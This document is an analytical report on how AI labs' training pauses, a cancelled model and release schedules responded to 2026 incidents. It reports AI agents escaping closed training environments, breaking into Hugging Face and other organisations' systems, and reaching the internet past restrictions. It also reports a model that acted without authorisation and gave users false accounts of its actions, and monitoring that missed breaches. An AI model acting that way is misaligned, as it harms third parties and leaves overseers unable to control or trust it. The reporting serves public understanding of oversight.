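Anthropic had probably already paused some training when it argued on 14 August that no pause was needed, because an interruption of several weeks after the 30 July disclosure would have included that date. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since the August report was about whether its most capable models required a general pause, and Anthropic had stopped only some of their training environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it needed time to install monitoring and strengthen the test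 environments. Still, anyone who read only the August report would have thought that Anthropic was carrying on as normal.

Some reporting overstated the response. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, but the company described a pause only in selected environments. Developers can usually remove some environments and continue training on other tasks, so such a pause need not stop a whole run.

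Axios's list of changes also included the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Anthropic had begun that effort in April, almost four months before it knew about the break-ins, because Mythos was valuable enough to attract skilled attackers. Product teams stopped work on most new features at the time, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to normal by early summer.

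In April, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after finding that it was adding them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. The company suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, and that the faults it missed may have contributed to those that happened. If the freeze slowed any release, the cause was routine quality control rather than a response to the incidents.

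Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day after its post about the pauses. It had also released Claude Opus 5 by the time of its September review. Fable 5.1 came out 33 days after Anthropic's first disclosure. Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, so the incidents cannot have delayed Fable 5.1 by more than 42 days. Anthropic had published no earlier launch date for the model, so there is no evidence of any delay.

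The halt in testing probably threatened the launch more than the halt in training did. Anthropic regularly runs these hacking tests before a release, and a nearly finished model cannot be released until the required tests are done. But the company's own tests stopped only briefly, which may be why the launch could go ahead so soon.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 before METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had completed its review of the incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had caught the previous Mythos model misbehaving four weeks earlier, did not get to test the new one before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain why.

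In Anthropic's simulated version of one break-in, the new models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that models may act differently in a simulation, and said that its standard safeguards would add protection in ordinary use. It did not make release conditional on eliminating the behaviour that had prompted the pauses.

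### No known pause at Meta or Google

Meta promised to investigate and to publish a full account. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes that promise but reports no halt to training, testing or releases. Meta launched Muse Code, an agent that writes software, on 5 August, the same day Reuters reported its admission.

Google is not known to have paused anything either. It did not confirm Gemini's break-ins until September, so it faced no public pressure over them during the summer. Google and Meta both announced updates to their leading models the week Astra came out.

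The companies may have made unannounced changes. Anthropic's training pause stayed private for about a month, and Meta or Google could also have paused training privately. But on the public evidence, an incident alone was not enough to make a developer pause. OpenAI's case was the most serious, because its agents found their own way out of a closed environment, worked together and attacked OpenAI itself. At Anthropic and Meta, a configuration error had left the environment open, so the companies had a simpler fault to fix.

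### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing the automation of AI research, in case a slowdown became necessary. The blogger thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and stresses that the employees were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

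*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories on the day it was published, according to the list akrolsmir saved that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. According to a count quoted by thezvi, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff and just over 3% of OpenAI's had signed.

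Many of the signatories were senior. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

No lab had accepted the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter demanded in 2023. The new letter had far more support inside the industry, but its demand was also much easier to accept. It asked governments to prepare for a slowdown that might never happen, so a company could endorse it without delaying any models. The signatories' stated reason was that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

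The break-in probably drew attention and signatures to the letter, but on 4 June Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The letter's main concern was also a different risk, that AI systems might soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to control the results.

Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter. The dates make this unlikely for OpenAI, which restricted its research systems as soon as it discovered the break-in, more than a week before the letter appeared. Anthropic's case is less clear, because it disclosed its incidents two days after the letter. But it halted the kinds of testing and training in which models might escape, and its own discoveries are enough to explain that. The letter may have made both companies more willing to talk about pausing. OpenAI described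 its two-week pause as part of "pacing model development", which was the letter's language.

### Were the pauses long enough?

The results are mixed by Helen Toner's test, which is that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. She considered OpenAI's pause a positive sign. The restart of OpenAI's largest run fit her test better than the two-week pause did, because the company made the restart conditional on new safety and security requirements. Anthropic similarly resumed most of its training but kept environments closed if they still needed checks. Outsiders could not verify that either company had set its requirements high enough.

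Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, was more critical. He told Nolan that the temporary changes were "a good first step", but he thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. He also said the field needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify. That objection applies to both pauses, since each company alone decided what to stop, when to resume and how much to reveal. The public learned of Anthropic's training pause only after most of the training had restarted.

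OpenAI may also have paused to keep its researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and argued that even more of its researchers would have left otherwise. A pause that helps a company keep its researchers might slow its progress less in the long run than continuing would.

In the week after the Hugging Face disclosure, some outside testers told reporters that they were getting days rather than weeks to examine a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argued that testing should start during training, because a badly behaved model can already cause harm then. The break-in supports his point, since it involved a research model that was never meant for release.

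### Delays to training and delays to release

The table separates the interruptions that the companies disclosed from their known effects on public releases.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long | Effect on a public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks | May have contributed to Astra's delay |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks, until 28 August | None known; the larger runs it held back were for later versions of Astra |
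| OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | OpenAI acknowledged a delay, length unknown |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks; some still closed on 31 August | None known |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for its own tests; longer for partners' | None known |
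| Meta | Nothing announced | – | None known |
| Google | Nothing announced | – | None known |

The incidents clearly delayed some training at two companies. Astra is the only model whose public release is known to have been delayed, and OpenAI had a separate reason to wait. Even so, OpenAI launched Astra as its new flagship just 44 days after the break-in was disclosed.

Delaying the largest run could have affected later releases, because OpenAI was using it to prepare future versions of Astra. A run that starts several weeks late can postpone a model that the public has not yet heard of. The effect is especially hard to measure here because OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that both OpenAI and Anthropic were said to be working on more powerful models already.

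## Mid-September to December 2026: a cancelled release, delayed training and continued launches

By the second week of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both launching models again and reportedly working on stronger ones. From then on, the same company often called for restraint and launched new products in the same month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress ten days before Anthropic launched its next model. In little more than a week, OpenAI launched two models, paused training for a second time and cancelled a flagship. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

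### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. According to the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His resignation drew a lot of attention to AI risk, but there is no sign that it changed any launch date.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the rate at which their models improve. Two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. It had hurt nobody and cost little, he wrote, but a more capable, equally misaligned group of agents could cause a catastrophe. He worried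 that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

This is the clearest case since 2023 of an incident changing what a developer said about pace. Anthropic had argued four weeks earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Its chief executive then wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

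Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he said, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

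But pacing, as he defined it, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

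Anthropic committed only to the first. OpenAI later did the same, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by the end of November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Several leading developers also signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models.

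Outsiders had no way to check the summer's pauses, a weakness that such evaluators could fix. thezvi doubts that they can yet, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and have not given evaluators everything an employee would see. None of the three steps postponed a particular model.

### OpenAI pauses training again

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Its task was harmless; according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, it was trying to work out who had written a blog post from a few clues and scraps of text. OpenAI's monitoring software detected the breach after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two more hours.

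OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route. Its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. When an agent failed to find what it was searching for, OpenAI had sometimes concluded that the agent had stayed inside the closed environment, although its requests had gone outside.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. The stated scope was broader than that of the two-week pause in the summer, which covered only reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent a repeat. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. When research restarted, it would begin a new run with extra alignment work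 and testing.

By September, OpenAI was stopping work more readily than it had in the spring. In late May one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission, but work continued until the agents had broken into two other companies. In September OpenAI halted work on its best models after a similar breach that did no known damage. Those models were more capable by then, which was itself a reason for caution, but OpenAI probably would not have reacted so strongly without the Hugging Face break-in.

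I don't know exactly how long this pause lasted, but it almost certainly ended within 67 days of the breach, at least for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. That model was out by 26 November, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have released it without evaluating it first.

OpenAI was also still discovering older incidents. Mediafax reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian health services portal without authorisation. OpenAI found the case on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It launched GPT-6 Astra between those two dates. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and it expected the review to take months.

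### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, a day after the reports of the second pause, news came that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's stated reasons were that the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation or tell users accurately what it had done. These faults are worse together than either is alone, because a user who receives a false report may never learn that the model acted without authorisation.

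OpenAI cancelled the model before release as a safety decision, because of how it behaved in tests rather than in response to an incident. The model is not known to have harmed anyone. Routine testing is supposed to lead to such decisions, but it rarely had. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with a fault it had only partly corrected, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra knowing it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. No earlier case since 2023 had led a developer to drop a flagship it was about to release.

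The break-in at Hugging Face may still have made OpenAI stricter, since unauthorised action was what had gone wrong there, but the model's own failure directly caused the cancellation.

The pause and the cancellation became public a day apart, but they probably concerned different models, or at least different training runs. OpenAI reportedly planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further, but not to resume training the model that had got past its internet restrictions.

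thezvi, in *AI #196*, his weekly newsletter of 26 November, mentions that OpenAI had recently released GPT-6.2 Astra along with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The public therefore waited at most eight weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra, counting from the first day of October. If OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 at the end of that month, the wait may have been much shorter. Even eight weeks would overstate the loss if GPT-6.2 was better than the cancelled model would have been, or if OpenAI had always planned to launch it in November.

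### Launches continue

Other launches went ahead throughout. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic, dates the release of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September and that of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November. By then Anthropic was also selling two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November.

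| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent reaches the internet, and a second pause follows | |
| 22 September | | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and Luna at about the same time |
| 28 September | News of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation | |
| Mid-October | | First of four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus mentions delayed pretraining | |
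| 9 November | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | | Gemini 4 Neon |
| By 26 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces the pretraining delay and a hold on general releases | |

The September launches are weak evidence about the effect of that month's events, since the models were presumably finished or nearly so. The November launches are more informative. Anthropic had paused some of its reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, and OpenAI had stopped work on its strongest models as recently as September, yet both were selling improved flagship models before the end of November. The pauses may have delayed those models or made them weaker.

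Only one gap in the release calendar is visible from outside, and only because of news reports about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, and without those reports, outsiders might have assumed it had skipped a number.

### Anthropic puts off its next training run

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing, in which he proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was doing on its own. He again rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Three of Anthropic's measures affect the timing of its models in different ways.

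First, Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the central passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company could then meet. The extra time was mainly for protecting the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) and improving its alignment. If Anthropic was still dissatisfied in January, it would wait longer.

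The natural time to wait for better security is before pretraining, because once training is under way there is something worth stealing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also replacing outside software with its own and improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments.

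As with the summer's pauses, the six-week delay does not necessarily push back the release by six weeks. Anthropic could make up some of the time in later training and testing, or lose more, and the model has no public launch date from which to measure a delay.

The second measure affects releases much more directly. Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, with no end date. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays", both internal and commercial, that had resulted from holding back launches. Most headlines were about the six weeks, but customers would notice the hold first because it can apply to models Anthropic has already trained.

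Anthropic's delay of Mythos in the spring is the obvious precedent, and it now looks longer than it did at the time. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the public waited about four months, roughly twice the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. In both cases the stated reason was what users might do with the model, rather than an accident.

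Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt, and the measure does not delay customers' access. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, which matters because AI now does so much of the work. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems.

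Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar a la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wanted Congress to make such rules binding on all frontier developers, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend. Regulators could also block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model. If Congress agreed, many future delays would be regulatory, like those in Italy in 2023 and at Anthropic in June, and their length would be easier to find out.

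Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models. These moves may slow the company more than the six-week training delay will, because the training run will eventually start, but the reassigned researchers are no longer making the next model more capable.

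### The summer's part in the decision

Amodei said the pretraining delay had nothing to do with "any safety or security incidents" or with a credible concern that one had happened. There are good reasons to believe him. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement can have legal consequences. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote there that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the new model from theft, which is a different danger from agents breaking out of a test. Anthropic had also been moving engineers to security since April, months before it knew about the break-ins.

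The prospectus also rules out some other explanations. In mid-November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, and that Coxon spoke to them. Both events came after Anthropic had decided on the delay, although they may have encouraged Amodei to emphasise it more in public.

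Nolan also mentions rumours, in the days before the essay, that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them when the essay appeared, and some experts thought some of the claims were probably overblown or based on mistakes. Even if the rumours were true, such a discovery would not be an incident in the usual sense, so it would not contradict Amodei's denial. It is also unlikely to have caused the pretraining delay, which Anthropic had disclosed about a month before the rumours spread.

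The main evidence that the summer's incidents influenced the delay is Amodei's first essay, which gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons to slow down. Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, so if the decision followed the essay, it came within 44 days. Anthropic's plans for the extra time also suggest a link. It suspected that faulty reinforcement learning environments had contributed to its own models' break-ins, and its plans included improving those environments.

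I think both accounts are right. No particular event set off the delay, but the break-ins had raised Amodei's standard for how much safety was enough, and that led to the delay. Better protection against theft would probably have taken some of the six weeks in any case. The summer's incidents could account for anything from none to most of the delay, and the public evidence can't narrow that range.

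### How six weeks became two or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a model from Eli Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

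Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its rivals, while the forecast is about when dangerous AI arrives. A company can lose six weeks relative to its competitors with little effect on that date.

The group's model tracks effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the group decides the amount of effective compute needed for certain milestones. The first milestone is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Later milestones are an AI that can fully automate AI research and one that can automate nearly all office work. As AI takes over more of the research, progress speeds up.

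The forecasters have three ways of estimating when the first milestone will arrive:

- **Time horizon.** METR, the evaluation group, measures the length of the programming tasks that models can complete, and the forecasters extend the trend.
- **Coding uplift.** This is how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies, and it is the forecasters' preferred input. They estimate how long it takes for the uplift minus one to double, then extend that trend. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the figure is 0.5. One doubling takes it to 1, meaning twice as fast, and another takes it to 2, meaning three times as fast.
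- **Revenue.** The forecasters use AI companies' sales as a further guide to how close the technology is to the milestone.

A policy's effect is the difference between the dates the model gives with and without it. The effect of Anthropic's delay is small because, as Lifland notes, the company is not stopping its research. While the pretraining run waits, staff can keep using existing models to improve their methods, and the January run will presumably benefit from what they learn. On this view, the delay sets the world back by about a twentieth of the six weeks.

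The 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay because it would apply to each new frontier model instead of one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period of rapid automation, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of most office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, still far less than the year or two that Amodei had hoped for. They explain that the delays are short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

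All these figures depend on guesses that the forecasters themselves find uncomfortable. Lifland and colleagues admit that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to the first milestone, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. Forecasts based on coding uplift avoid some of these problems but still assume that a recent trend will continue into a period unlike any so far. Lifland adds that the model probably underestimates the pretraining delay slightly.

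The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown, so it has some reason to regard Anthropic's step as small. But it called the step a move in the right direction and said its own estimate was slightly too low, which one would not expect from a biased critic.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days should therefore not be taken literally, but the ranking of the measures is more reliable. Delaying one training run while research continues probably does less than a waiting period that applies to every new model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), the forecasters suspect that a cap on the computing power used for research would be as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and they would prefer to have both. Amodei wants to block models that pass certain levels of ability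 without matching improvements in safety.

The forecast also doesn't cover how Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks spent making a model much harder to steal could be very useful, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day as they would have otherwise.

### Investors, critics and rivals

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, but this may have had causes other than investors rewarding caution. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it. The company's value had also fallen from $2 trillion at one point on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News, and AI shares in general had been falling.

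Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, so the listing is better evidence of what investors thought. In November they put $81 billion into Anthropic, in the largest share sale of its kind on record. A few weeks earlier, the company had told them about the delay and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. At the least, a delay of this size did not prevent a developer from raising that much money.

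Customers had less to react to, because the models they were paying for remained available and Fable 5.2 was only three weeks old. A long hold on new releases would frustrate them more than a late start to pretraining would.

Some critics thought Anthropic had given up too little. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Those objections are fair, although evaluators inside the company could check both the date and the safety work if Anthropic let them. Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too much. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argued that the proposed law would give regulators unchecked power over AI and help the largest companies shut out everyone else.

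Google announced no comparable delay. In September one of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wanted to slow. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and said it ranked first among programming agents in an independent ranking, and thezvi found early users remarkably positive about it. Anthropic's restraint can't explain much of that success, because Anthropic had released its newest flagship only nine days earlier, and the pretraining run it postponed would barely have begun even without the delay.

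## Release intervals before and after the incidents

If incidents slow frontier releases, the effect may be too small to detect in any one launch but still lengthen the average gap between launches. For three years, however, the average gap shrank. OpenAI and Anthropic each launched flagships more than twice as often in early 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI kept roughly its earlier pace after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Whether Anthropic also kept its pace depends on which of its models count as flagships. These averages rest on very few launches, so a delay of several weeks could easily go undetected.

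### Shorter gaps at both companies

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives the dates of 67 flagship releases by seven companies, from GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35 over the same periods. The series ends five days before the disclosure, so it works well as a baseline.

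The figures depend on which models count as flagships. An average gap is determined only by the time between the first and last launches and the number of launches. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists six Opus, Sonnet and Fable models that Anthropic launched between 5 February and 30 June 2026. The five gaps between them total 145 days and average 29, exactly Segreto's figure. But two of the six were Sonnet models, which are cheaper than Opus, and without them the average is 41 days.

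The last column below repeats that exercise, leaving out smaller and cheaper models.

| Average gap in days | Segreto's count | Top models only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 116 | 118 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 55 | 68 |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 29 | 41 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 103 | 109 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 52 | 72 |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | 35 | 51 |

The stricter count gives longer gaps, but they still shrink by more than half in two years. OpenAI's 51-day average comes from four launches in 2026: GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. An average near 35 days would require counting at least one more release. The 2024 averages are the least reliable because each is based on three launches. If OpenAI's April 2024 update to GPT-4 Turbo counted as a fourth, the company's average for that year would drop from 109 days to 84.

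Epoch AI's dates aren't always launch dates. Its list dates the first GPT-4 Turbo to 25 January 2024, 80 days after OpenAI launched it. Most of its dates for 2025 and 2026 are within a day of those in other accounts.

GovAI's 375 releases are less useful as a check because they evidently include far more than flagship models, which made sense for comparing access between countries. They cover four companies from June 2018 to May 2026 and average one release every eight days, even though those companies released very little in some of those years. Segreto's seven companies averaged one every 18 days over a much busier period.

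Release intervals shortened over the long run partly because labs began to release their improvements in smaller pieces. Segreto points out that they stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship, a switch they can make only once. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, likewise describes models as evolving through continuous, incremental updates. A company that splits one large improvement into three launches cuts its average gap by two thirds without progressing any faster.

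### Why the industry's gap shrinks faster

Across the industry, Segreto's average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29, then 14, then 8 in the first part of 2026. Much of that fall would have happened even if no company had sped up, because each new company that releases models shortens the combined gap. For example, seven companies that each released a model every 56 days would together average one every 8 days.

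*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the 265 days to 22 September 2026, or one every 19 days. Ten Chinese companies released at least 28 more in the same period. Including them shortens the average gap to about six days, the figure in the article's headline, but doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic was releasing models faster.

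Segreto calls this a composition effect and warns against reading too much into the industry figure. His count may also omit some launches. He wrote that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and an update on 9 July. Including them would have shortened the industry's gap slightly more.

The average gap between releases across the industry is nearly useless for judging whether incidents slowed releases. If OpenAI stopped releasing models altogether, the average might still fall, provided that enough other companies started releasing them. The gaps before and after the incidents therefore have to be compared separately for each company.

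### Four reasons why the 2026 counts disagree

Sullivan (2026), in a Fast Company article that the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, compared the two halves of the year. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half to 26 in the second (up to late September), while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. The Arabic text describes both companies as speeding up, but a longer gap means slower releases. If these figures are accurate, OpenAI, which had the most serious incident, appears to have slowed a little, while Anthropic appears to have sped up a lot.

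A later count by Amar Ujala, an Indian news outlet, gives a very different impression. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) found that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 new models between 7 October and 18 November, or about one every three and a half days. Earlier that year, the same four companies had released 32, or one every nine days.

| Count | Companies | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
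| Segreto | 7 | March 2023 to 16 July 2026 | 67 |
| 新智元 | 2 | 1 January to 22 September 2026 | 14 |
| Amar Ujala | 4 | 1 January to 18 November 2026 | 44 |
| GovAI | 4 | June 2018 to May 2026 | 375 |

Much of the disagreement between the counts comes from how they treat variants. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol (the most powerful), Luna (the fastest) and Terra (in between). Amar Ujala counted these as three models, while Segreto counted a family launched on the same day only once. Amar Ujala's total also includes light models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are not flagships.

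A model previewed before its general release has two possible release dates. OpenAI gave selected partners GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released it generally on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. Ojha's *Model Mania* described the July release as the model "finally" rolling out. The June date puts the launch in the first half of the year, and the July date puts it in the second. Counting general releases, OpenAI went 77 days from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and then 56 to GPT-6 Astra, which looks like an acceleration. If GPT-5.6 is dated from its preview, the gaps are 64 and 69 days, which looks like a slight slowdown.

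**Restricted models** raise a similar problem. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, so a count of public launches excludes it. GovAI noted several such trusted-access releases in the first five months of 2026. As these releases become more common, the count omits more of what developers are building.

The choice of start and end dates affects the average interval most when there are few launches. Sullivan's second half ended in late September, just after both companies launched models on 22 September. Anthropic had by then released two Opus models and one Fable since 1 July, an average of one every 28 days. If the period had ended on 8 November, the day before Fable 5.2 was released, the same three launches would have averaged one every 44 days. Amar Ujala's six weeks also end on a launch day, and a period chosen because it was busy will show frequent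 launches whatever the usual pace.

Sullivan adds that the time between wholly new flagships barely changed at either company during 2026. Many of the extra launches were repackaged or repriced versions of existing models. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, all launched on 22 September, are good examples. Mint's *OpenAI & Anthropic Launch Cheaper AI Models Days After Urging Caution* reported that the companies presented them as cost-efficient tools for everyday business rather than as frontier research.

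### Equal windows on either side of 21 July

A fairer test uses windows of equal length and applies the same rule to both. The table below covers the 120 days before 21 July 2026 and the 120 days after it, ending on 18 November. It excludes 21 July itself, when Google happened to release Gemini 3.6 Flash, and models available only to vetted users. For each company, "top" means its highest tier on general sale at the time.

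| Developer and tier | 23 March to 20 July | 22 July to 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, top | GPT-5.5 (23 April); GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September); GPT-6.2 Astra (between 9 and 18 November) |
| OpenAI, other | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna (9 July) | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September); GPT-6.1 Sol (September); GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol (by 18 November) |
| Anthropic, top | Opus 4.7 (16 April); Opus 4.8 (28 May); Fable 5 (9 June) | Fable 5.1 (1 September); Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
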